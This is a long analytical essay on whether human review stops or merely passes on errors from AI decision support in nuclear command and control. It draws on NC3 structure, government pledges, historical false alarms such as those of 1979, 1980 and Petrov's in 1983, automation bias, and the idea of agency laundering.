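# Does human judgment stop or pass on the influence of AI advice in nuclear decisions?

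## How machine advice reaches a nuclear decision

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn a government of attack, inform its leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. The American version has about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing paper for members of Congress. Most of these systems also serve conventional forces.

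Computers have been part of this structure since the Cold War. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) reports that nuclear operations have used automation and early forms of AI for decades. It predicts that modern machine learning will spread through these operations. Machine learning is software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Several governments have responded by promising that a human will always make the decision to use a nuclear weapon.

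That promise settles who decides, but not how much a machine may contribute to what that person believes. Most of the software at issue is decision support, which gives a person assessments, options or recommendations but cannot act on them. The usual safeguard, called a human in the loop, means that nothing happens until a person approves it. A decision can fully meet that requirement and still be based on a machine's mistake.

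### From the sensor to the president

The example here is the American chain because it is the best documented. India and Pakistan, by contrast, place nuclear decisions under collective bodies led by their prime ministers, and China has a simpler system with less old hardware to replace.

Suppose an infrared satellite detects a burst of heat over a missile field, which could be exhaust from rocket motors. Ground radars later pick up any objects in flight, and software compares the signals with preset thresholds, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path. As a safeguard, the American system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*). Even at this early stage, AI could offer advice by classifying an object as a missile or a decoy, or by flagging a sensor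 as faulty.

The alert goes to operators and analysts in a command centre. Within moments, software calculates each weapon's trajectory, likely point of impact and time left, and checks the tracks against intelligence databases for signs of a false alarm. People verify the output, but Saltini and colleagues add that short timelines leave much of the calculation to software, which also flags what is most urgent. An analyst must also ask whether a crisis is under way or the other side has announced a test. A language model could summarise the relevant intelligence reports, and so influence which facts the analyst sees first.

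Senior officers at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon then review the combined data, compare it with other sources such as airborne radar, and decide whether to take the matter higher. If they do, the president joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense and other advisers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). One purpose of NC3 is to provide the president with advice on possible responses, and Strategic Command, the military command responsible for American nuclear forces, already has software that quickly sets out options and their consequences. A more capable system could rank those options or predict the adversary's reply.

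The president alone can give the order. According to a reference sheet from Brookings (2020), the president proves his or her identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit" and sends the order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, where the Secretary of Defense or another official would generally confirm that it came from the president. Launch crews then carry out their own verification. These checks establish that the order is authentic, not that the warning was true, so someone must normally catch a false warning before the president gives the order.

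Software can influence a nuclear decision without having any power to launch weapons, and its influence need not enter through nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, stresses the adjacent systems, namely conventional surveillance, intelligence analysis, and general-purpose language models that staff use to think through a problem. He warns that the output of these tools can feed into nuclear planning without attribution, and that leaders may not know AI has contributed to their picture of events. A president could be told truthfully that no computer recommended a strike and still be relying on several judgments made by computers.

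### The minutes available

Long-range missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines closer to shore in perhaps half that time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). To retaliate before the attack damaged its weapons or its command system, the United States would have to detect, assess, communicate, decide and launch within that period. Mechanical and administrative steps take up part of it, so the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose, according to the analysts' estimate in the 2024 *Defense Primer*.

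The deadline depends partly on policy, because it applies only to a government that wants to be able to launch before incoming warheads land. Some analysts outside the US government question whether the United States should keep that option, because the time pressure could lead to an accidental launch. Other nuclear decisions would be slower. Shanahan notes that leaders might deliberate for days or weeks in a worsening conventional war. They would then have time to check what a machine's assessment was based on, but many more machine-assisted reports could also build up.

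Speed is one of the main attractions of AI in this setting. Faster processing could leave the president more of those 10 minutes for thought, but it could equally speed up the whole operation. Daryl Kimball argued in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech to a conference of Nobel laureates, that greater speed may endanger human oversight of both key decisions and the plans behind them.

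### What governments have promised

In a 2022 working paper on responsible practices for nuclear-weapon states, France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly committed to maintaining "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. The American Nuclear Posture Review of the same year used almost the same wording but included the words "human in the loop", and the Biden administration repeated the policy in an October 2024 framework on AI in national security, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024).

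A month later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, describe this as an echo of the 2022 text, but it is narrower. The 2022 wording covers actions that *inform* a decision, which appears to include warning and advice, while the American and Chinese leaders spoke only of the decision itself. Even the 2022 wording calls only for human control and involvement, and an officer who reads and forwards a machine's assessment is involved. Neither text limits what AI may recommend or requires anyone to disclose that a recommendation came from AI.

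Later statements have not closed this gap. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, assured senators that AI would remain subordinate to human authority, but also said his command would use it to "enable and accelerate decision-making". Both can be true, because AI can influence a decision that a human has the authority to make. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reported modest progress on commitments since 2024 and gave the Chinese agreement as the example. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command*, published in November 2026, still treated human launch authority as a broad political principle that needed operational safeguards.

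When Saltini and Pan wrote, some nuclear-armed states had also made no explicit commitment to keep a human in the loop, and the two saw no simple way to verify the commitments that did exist. Their main objection is that such a commitment guarantees an operator's presence without establishing how often the operator would catch a mistake. In their example, a system invents threat data. A backup system might correct the error, or an operator might check the original sensor data. If both safeguards fail, officials draw up strike recommendations around the false threat. The danger depends on how likely each safeguard is to fail.

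### What is in use in 2026

Much of NC3 is classified, and public accounts mix observation with inference. The most reliable information is about conventional automation. Saltini and colleagues list software that assesses threats from sensor data, tracks the readiness of nuclear forces, presents options to commanders and composes launch messages once a human has decided. Agahi wrote in November, in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), that American early-warning systems remain semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data.

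There is less evidence about newer AI. In March 2026 the current head of Strategic Command called AI and machine learning "integral" to the command's mission because they help to analyse and interpret large streams of data. Kimball quotes the remark as a sign of danger. It is good evidence that the command uses AI, but it does not identify the systems or show whether any of them contribute to missile warning or to the president's options. Scharre and Depp give a less alarming account, in which nuclear applications are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They mention continuing work on AI for the cybersecurity of NC3, but that work protects the system and is not closely related to advice about an attack. They also report that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. So AI is already used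 in the adjacent systems that worry Shanahan, whatever its role in NC3 itself.

Several other projects are plans or prototypes:

- The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.
- Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Agahi describes its benefits as conditional on success.
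- Senior officers see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. Missile defence is separate from nuclear launch, though the two draw on similar warnings.

Experts disagree about how far AI has been integrated into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In July 2025, Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that advanced AI was already being integrated. They based this partly on agreements between AI companies and the American nuclear weapons laboratories, which is weak evidence because those laboratories do research and do not run the warning system. Two months later, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or into formal decision procedures. This is hard to reconcile with Cotton, who had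 told Congress in March that AI was central to modernising NC3, unless Shanahan meant "directly" in a narrow sense. We can say with confidence that automated decision support is in service and that AI helps Strategic Command interpret data, but none of these accounts identifies a fielded AI model that recommends nuclear options to a president.

### Relying on a machine too much or too little

Whether machine advice is dangerous depends heavily on how people treat it. Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita divide the effects of this bias into two kinds of error in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024).

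A commission error occurs when someone acts on wrong machine advice. In the British Post Office scandal, a faulty accounting system, which did not use AI, reported missing money. Officials believed it despite substantial contrary evidence, and 736 people who ran local branches were wrongly prosecuted. An omission error occurs when someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert. In 2016, a Tesla driver was watching a film when the car's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Neither the car nor the driver braked in time, and the driver died. In a warning centre, a commission error would mean believing a false warning of an attack, and an omission error would mean missing a real attack.

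People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject machine advice that is correct, or at least better than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues discuss a related bias against automation in their study of AEGIS, the US Navy's air-defence system. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people, although the ship's AEGIS data showed the aircraft climbing rather than diving towards them. A general instruction to distrust the computer would not have helped that crew.

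The aim is calibrated trust, meaning reliance that rises and falls with a system's actual accuracy. An operator with calibrated trust might accept a classifier's output for a type of launch it has identified correctly many times, but demand other evidence for a type it has rarely encountered. Calibrated trust is difficult to achieve in nuclear warning because there is no track record of how these systems perform in real attacks.

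### Where the two views part

On the firebreak view, human judgment stops machine errors from leading to nuclear action, because people question the software's output, put it in context and consider the consequences. The best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computerised missile warning to be false.

On the laundering view, people under pressure tend to pass on the machine's conclusion and its framing of the situation. When an officer or adviser repeats that conclusion, those higher up take it for human judgment and may trust it more than they would have trusted the machine.

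These positions differ on four questions. Do military and security professionals accept machine advice when it is wrong? Do experimental findings hold for nuclear decisions, where the stakes are far higher and there are very few minutes to decide? Does a human reviewer add independent evidence, or only a second reading of the same output? Does a machine's conclusion become more credible because a person has handled it?

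## The view that human judgment stops machine error

The view that human judgment stops machine error is close to stated American policy. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton said in his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* that Strategic Command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" to help leaders respond when time is short. He said AI would inform people faster, but "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024), he told an audience in Washington a month later that his headquarters did not have a WOPR, the computer that controls American missiles in the film *WarGames*, and never would. The officers in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* also rule out a machine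 deciding alone, though some would accept a human "on the loop", who supervises the system and can interrupt it but does not have to approve its actions.

These statements assume that the person who decides will notice when the machine is wrong, and the argument for that is older than modern AI. In June 1980, after three false alarms in two weeks, Defense Secretary Harold Brown (1980) told President Jimmy Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that the automated parts of the warning system would sometimes give misleading indications. He wrote that the Pentagon had therefore made "human safeguards" an integral part of the system, and he was confident that they would catch every false alert, whatever its cause.

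### Why people might catch the error

People can use information that the machine never received. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Stanford researcher Herbert Lin (2025) gives the example of the American false alarm of November 1979, when simulated attack data reached live warning screens. He argues that an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic exercise contains the same data as a real attack. Recognising the mistake required someone who could look beyond the sensor data. An officer can do this by asking whether there is a political crisis, or by telephoning a radar station to find out what its crew can see.

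High stakes should also make people warier of AI advice than they are of a navigation app's directions, because an officer who passes on a false warning risks a nuclear war. Jon Wolfsthal, director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, has remarked that presidents do not readily trust anyone on these matters, and a president who doubts generals has little reason to defer to software. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that a leader who proposed trusting AI with nuclear war would soon lose the power to do so, since only 3 per cent of Americans think we should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". It adds that authoritarian rulers are even less willing to hand such decisions to anyone or anything else. These points are better evidence that leaders will not delegate nuclear decisions to AI than that its advice will not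 influence them. Wolfsthal himself is not reassured. He told Politico, in remarks that Futurism reported, that he could find no standing Pentagon guidance on whether and how to integrate AI into nuclear command.

A leader who believes a false warning may still decline to act on it, so human judgment can prevent a launch even when nobody detects the error. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Lin wants people to make the decision partly because wisdom, compassion and mercy have a role in it, and he suspects that anyone without a genuine fear of nuclear war is the wrong person to decide. The United States also has less need to decide within the 30-minute missile flight time, because most analysts expect its missile submarines to survive a first strike and be able to retaliate.

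Finally, procedure demands confirmation. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, two senators who investigated the alarms of that June, describe the same cross-check between satellites and ground radars that the American system uses today. Officers then conferred in up to three stages:

- Duty officers at the command posts held a Missile Display Conference to evaluate the data.
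- If the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command responsible for warning, saw a possible threat, a Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
- A Missile Attack Conference would have brought in the president. By October 1980 nobody had ever convened one.

### November 1979

On 9 November 1979, simulated data for a large Soviet attack entered the live warning computers at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A later summary by the Archive lists 1,400 missiles on the screens. Most accounts blame a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. But after four months of tests, NORAD's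 commander reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

The screens agreed with one another, so doubts had to come from other sources. Some officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, and radar sites told the warning centre that they saw no attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Satellites showed nothing either. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the test data ran for three minutes and NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way. The National Security Archive's summary says NORAD concluded at that point that an attack was under way, apparently because a word was dropped. In the meantime, ten fighters and the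 president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president on board.

The best-known story about this alarm, which the National Security Archive quotes, comes from a 1996 memoir by Robert Gates, who had worked for Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and later ran the CIA. At three in the morning, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, telephoned him to report about 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked Odom to confirm the launch and the targets, and to check that American bombers were getting ready. In a second call, Odom reported 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he did not wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called again to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

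The story is second-hand and may belong to a different night. Gates mentions exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, but the alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2.26 a.m., and Odom wrote that he had monitored the conference call that night. Whatever its date, the story supports only some of the arguments for the firebreak view. Brzezinski was neither sceptical of the warning nor reluctant to retaliate. The practice of asking for confirmation held him back, together with sensors that gave correct readings in time.

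### June 1980

The alarms of 1980 were easier to recognise as false. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and nobody took any action. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles while the Pentagon's alternate command centre showed 9,000, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter.

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles approaching from submarines. Eighteen seconds later the number rose to 200. Officers there called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The officers still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, as standing procedure required even when the data were ambiguous. The display cleared, then showed an attack by land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first indication, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles,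 and soon afterwards 220 more that had supposedly landed.

Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the sequence that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing very different attacks. Officers could compare sensor readings with the computer's messages because key sensors fed the command centres directly, according to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded two days later.

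The fault was in a small computer that prepared NORAD's messages to the other command posts. It constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and stayed correct, but nobody at NORAD could see what the computer was sending to the other posts.

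The alarm lasted 32 minutes, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off before it ended. NORAD changed its software to catch a repeat of the error. When the fault recurred on 6 June, the new software did not identify it at once, and bomber crews started their engines again. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), people contained this second alarm at a lower level, without a Threat Assessment Conference.

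Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the human part correctly evaluated" the false data and "prevented any irrevocable reaction". In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, the defence analyst Peter Huessy uses their findings to rebut the claim that false warnings nearly led the United States into war. GAO, Congress's auditor, was less reassured, however. Its report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) states that the recent false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators asked how close anyone had come to launching a weapon, and no one had come close. GAO was also concerned about forces moving in response to false data, which happened three times in seven months and which Soviet officers might have noticed.

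### Petrov in 1983

*The Algorithm and the Bomb*, by Nazir and Imtiaz, describes a Soviet missile warning in 1983. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre outside Moscow, when the Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. The system rated the warning as highly reliable. Tensions were already high because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before.

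Petrov later gave several reasons for his doubts. He expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar could not confirm the launches, although radar would have taken some minutes longer to detect real missiles. The false alarm turned out to have been caused by sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

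In a 2013 BBC interview, Petrov said he telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported the alarm as a malfunction, although popular versions often have him disobeying orders by keeping it to himself. He may not have been the only source of the warning. David Hoffman, who interviewed him for the *Washington Post* in 1999, wrote that the system had already alerted the General Staff automatically because so many launches had appeared in quick succession. Russia's mission to the United Nations argued in 2006 that no one person could have started or prevented a nuclear war that night, since a decision to launch would have needed confirmation from several systems.

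If the Russian mission was right, Petrov mattered less than his legend suggests, but the human safeguard was stronger because it did not depend on him. We can't be sure, because we know too little about how the General Staff would have handled a confirmed warning. Petrov himself was never certain that the alarm was false. He also told the BBC that other officers on his team, who unlike him had purely military training, would probably have reported an attack. If he was right, the safeguard depended on who was on duty, which is a serious problem for the view that human judgment stops machine error.

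### What the surviving record leaves out

Melissa Parke (2023), who campaigns against nuclear weapons, cites many past near misses in which a person trusted their own judgment over a machine's information. She fears that next time, with AI involved, nobody will stop the launch. Supporters and opponents of AI in nuclear command therefore rely on the same stories, which are a selected sample.

Survival is one cause of the selection. A false alarm that led to nuclear war would have killed many of the people who might have studied it and destroyed much of the evidence. Survivors will therefore always see a record in which somebody stopped every false alarm, whether officers are extremely reliable or have been lucky. Secrecy is another cause. Brown told Carter that the Pentagon should make its repairs "with a minimum of publicity", and the public did not learn of the alarm of 28 May 1980 until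 the National Security Archive published the documents in 2012. Cases that made officials look bad may still be classified, and the Soviet record is thinner than the American one.

Defenders of the firebreak view can cite a full count instead of famous cases. According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD and the other command posts held 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 on detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms led to a Threat Assessment Conference. Two were the alarms of 9 November and 3 June. The third occurred when a radar misidentified a decaying rocket body as a missile from a submarine off Oregon. The Pentagon woke Odom at four in the morning about this alarm, and he found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*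 (2022). The fourth was a real Soviet training launch. Odom told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that its possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. None of the 147 conferences led officials to report an attack to the president.

This is much better evidence than a handful of anecdotes, but it proves less than it seems to. If each conference was an independent test with the same probability *p* that people would let a mistaken alarm through, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate consistent with the record at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For 147 tests it is about 2 per cent, or about two failures a year at nearly 100 conferences a year. Most of the 147 were probably easy cases, too. For the four serious alarms alone, the highest consistent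 rate is 53 per cent. Nobody believes the true rate was that high, but there are too few successes to justify that confidence, so it has to rest on knowledge of how the safeguards worked.

Smaller failures partly avoid the survival problem because they leave witnesses. If people often believed false warnings, the archives should contain retaliation orders that someone cancelled at the last minute. The American documents from 1979 and 1980 contain precautionary moves and a national security adviser who was ready to recommend retaliation, but no such order. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, thinks nervous officials might have launched the bombers if one of that period's false alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The record contains no case of that combination.

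### Machines that nobody trusted

The officers of 1980 also expected the computers to fail, an advantage that users of a better system may lack. NORAD spokesmen told Senate investigators that random faults might produce false information two or three times a year. Brown wrote that the June alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computer system. The network was large (GAO counted 84 computers and over 10 million software instructions), but its errors were crude. Random twos made each screen show a different attack.

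Modern AI could remove both advantages. Operators of a classifier that had been right for years would have little practice in doubting it, and its mistakes might look coherent and appear on every screen at once, as the simulated attack did in 1979. Experiments on algorithm aversion suggest that people quickly lose trust in software after seeing it make a mistake, but this would help only operators who had already seen the classifier fail.

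The best reply is that the officers' suspicion came from the equipment as much as from their attitude. Brown explains in the memorandum that the sensor indications appeared on the same boards as the computer's output. Because the boards showed no sensor detections, duty officers knew from the start that the alarm was probably false. Engineers could preserve that comparison in a system that uses AI by showing operators the original sensor readings alongside the machine's assessment.

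But in the reply, the firebreak depends on how the system is designed. Lin imagines an automated chain that begins with satellites and radars and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader would have only the information the AI provided, and automation bias would make it harder to question. Although Lin calls humans the most important element of nuclear command, he does not share Brown's confidence that they will catch every error. Cotton also seems to consider the matter unsettled. In the speech where he promised human-led tools, he called for research into the risks of AI's "indirect integration" into nuclear decisions.

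Distrust also carries a risk, and Brown was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause officers to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether controllers who had handled erroneous data so well could have dealt with a real attack that followed it. In 1979 Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and was disturbed by the complacency about them.

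### When the machine is right

The USS *Vincennes*'s shooting down of an airliner is the hardest case for the view that human judgment stops machine error, because the crew introduced the error. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Members of the crew identified the aircraft as a possible F-14 fighter, and it did not answer their radio warnings. As it came nearer they called out falling altitudes, although the ship's computer had tracked it correctly. The captain had only a few minutes to decide, and he shot the aircraft down. A US Navy investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part.

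The crew interpreted the machine's data in light of the situation, as the argument from context recommends, but the battle in progress and the airport's military traffic misled them. In 1979, a quiet political situation had helped officers doubt a false warning of attack. Context moves people towards what they already expect, which helps when they expect peace but can be disastrous when they expect war. Human judgment is therefore likely to be least effective at stopping machine error in a crisis, when a false warning would be most dangerous.

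Supporters can answer that the *Vincennes* was defending itself with conventional missiles. The captain believed he could lose his ship if he waited, and nobody required a second type of sensor or a conference of senior officers before he fired. A nuclear decision has those safeguards, and a country whose submarines would survive an attack can wait. This reply has merit, but it credits procedure and reluctance to launch with stopping errors that the firebreak view says judgment also helps stop. It is also weaker for a government that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike, because waiting may seem as dangerous to that government as it did to the captain.

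### Whether a leader is the better judge

Some people draw the more radical conclusion that the human may be the less reliable part. A president might have had little preparation for a nuclear crisis, would have only minutes to decide and few people to consult, and might be frightened, exhausted or angry. Software has none of those weaknesses, and engineers can test it on thousands of simulated attacks, far more than any president could practise on. If a machine proved better at telling real attacks from false ones, a leader who overruled it would on average make the outcome worse.

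A milder version leaves the decision with people. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* argues that officials should use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate, because nuclear strategy depends on predicting an adversary's response in situations with almost no precedent. The lack of precedent makes prediction difficult for the models too. Lin thinks AI is less risky where people can check its output against a clear truth, and poorly suited to subjective assessments such as an adversary's intent. Simulated attacks can show how well a classifier recognises the attacks its designers imagined, but not how it would handle an event like that of November 1979, when the data perfectly depicted an attack that did not exist.

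The argument also treats detecting an attack and deciding how to respond as one decision. A machine might well be better than a tired president at detecting whether missiles are in flight. But whether to kill millions of people in response isn't a question of accuracy. A leader who decides not to retaliate after a false warning prevents a catastrophe, even if they judged the evidence no better than the machine did. So a government could accept that machines are better at detecting attacks and still have good reason to leave the response to a person, relying on that person's restraint rather than their ability to spot the error.

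## The view that people pass on machine conclusions and give them authority

A leader's restraint depends partly on what the leader believes. A president who suspects that a warning is false has a strong reason to wait, but that reason weakens when several trusted officers say the attack is real. On the laundering view, those officers may only be repeating a computer's conclusion.

This view combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a machine's influence survives human review, so that reviewers who read the output and think about it still end up close to the machine's conclusion. To test this, researchers must look at what reviewers do when the machine is wrong. The second is that review makes the conclusion look more legitimate, even when the reviewer has added nothing to the case for it. To test that, researchers must find out whether the people who hear from the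 reviewer believe a conclusion more readily when it comes from a person.

One can accept that people pass on machine conclusions without accepting that they give them authority. If a duty officer forwards a computer's false warning with a note that nobody has had time to check it, the error is passed on, but readers know where it came from. If the officer instead writes "we assess that an attack is under way", the same error gains an officer's authority. When a reviewer rejects the machine's conclusion and reaches a different one, no machine conclusion is left to gain human authority.

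A good classifier is useful only if it influences the people who use it. The worry is that it may influence them just as strongly when it is wrong.

### Choosing freely within a machine's frame

The best argument that AI's influence survives human judgment is that software has much of its effect beforehand, by shaping the material that people judge. This argument does not assume that officers are lazy or do whatever a computer recommends. For example, during a tense week between two nuclear-armed states, one government's staff might use AI to prepare the president's daily briefing.

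The process starts when software selects what an analyst reads. Suppose 5,000 reports arrive overnight and the software shows her 40. Several describe missile submarines leaving port, but the software leaves out a notice that the port is about to close for dredging, which could explain the departures. The analyst can read all 40 reports carefully and correctly judge them accurate. She can ask for the rest, but nothing in the 40 suggests that anything important is missing.

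The software also determines which question the analysts try to answer. Its summary is headed "How likely is an attack this week?", so they argue hard about whether the answer is 30 or 60 per cent. An equally sensible heading, "Why have the submarines sailed?", would have led them to look for explanations, and one of them might have found the dredging notice.

A machine's number also anchors an analyst's estimate. Suppose she gives the machine's figure a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1. Her final estimate is (1 − *w*) times her own figure plus *w* times the machine's. If she would have said 10 per cent on her own, the machine gives 70 per cent and *w* is one third, she ends up at 30 per cent. She has rejected the machine's figure and can truthfully say she used her own judgment, but her estimate has tripled. If her trust were calibrated, *w* would shrink towards zero in the cases the software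 handles badly. An analyst who can't tell which cases those are may give the machine's figure the same weight every time.

Early ideas influence leaders in a similar way. AI Frontiers describes a documented tendency to "lock in" on the first concepts they hear, and notes that many of the most dangerous options in the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in the first days, before President Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them. The article warns about missiles that shorten the time for a decision, not about AI advice. But software is usually faster than a staff meeting, so the first idea leaders hear may well come from an AI system.

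Finally, the software narrows the options. It offers the president three military responses, ranked by expected losses. The president may pick any of them or ask for a fourth, which the staff could work out if they had a day. With less than 10 minutes to decide, the president is more or less limited to the list. Calling the other leader may not be on it, simply because the programmers built the software to compare strikes.

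Each person in this story made a free choice rather than obeying a computer, so an inspector would have to conclude that a human made the decision. The final recommendation may even be reasonable given the 40 reports, the heading, the estimate and the list, so a reviewer who checks only that last step will tend to approve it.

An officer can see the machine's number and the list of options, and can question both. The machine's selection of reports is harder to resist because the officer cannot tell that a report is missing. Opaque software makes this worse, since a reviewer who cannot find out why a model dropped a report cannot judge whether it should have. Jon Wolfsthal, whose remark about presidents' distrust supported the firebreak view, told PC Gamer that he feared recommendations "that people aren't equipped to understand".

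The example shows that influence can survive careful review, but not how often it does or how strong it is.

### What "laundering" means

The idea of laundering comes from writing about companies, schools and courts. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham argue that people can hide responsibility in much the same way that criminals launder money, by mixing illegal cash with legal income so that all of it looks legal. In their example, a university department head wants to abolish a subject without facing the anger of the colleagues who teach it. She has the power to do it alone, but she gives the decision to a committee whose members she knows all want the subject gone. When people complain, she says that the committee decided.

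On their definition, a person launders their agency when five things are true:

1. The person is morally responsible for some matter.
2. The person makes sure that something else, such as a committee or an algorithm, is part of the cause of what happens.
3. The person presents it, openly or by implication, as having qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how far the person caused the outcome.
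5. As a result, the person fails to account properly for events that they are responsible for.

The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If the head of department had set up the committee because she believed in democratic decisions, she would not have been laundering anything, even if she could predict the result. She would owe her colleagues only an explanation for setting up the committee, which she could give truthfully.

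In these cases a person hides behind a process or a machine, whereas the laundering view of nuclear advice describes nearly the reverse, a machine's conclusion hidden behind a person. Rubel and colleagues touch on that possibility in the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after referring to COMPAS, a program that had rated him as likely to reoffend. The judge said that Loomis's conduct and history had led him to a similar conclusion. Rubel and colleagues accept that the judge may have been "confabulating", or supplying his own reasons for a result the software had already reached. If so, his explanation hid the software's part in the sentence. They don't claim that this happened, and they conclude that the case was not laundering, because the state's supreme court required judges to support any use of the scores with independent factors.

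A nuclear adviser could do the same sincerely. The adviser might read an AI assessment, find good reasons to agree with it, and tell the president "in my judgment, this is an attack". Rubel and colleagues leave open whether laundering has to be intentional, but they think their definition allows for inadvertent laundering.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) examines who gets blamed after an accident. The title refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

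One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident, although it also criticised the way the plant was run.

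Blame does not always fall this way. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press reports blamed the software. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had spent months on it before the public heard. A false nuclear alarm that became public at once, with a named officer who had approved it, would be much more like Three Mile Island.

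Moral crumple zones matter to the laundering view because they affect how much people trust the machine. If officials blame each failure on the officer on duty, the software will seem better than it is, and the next officer will rely on it more.

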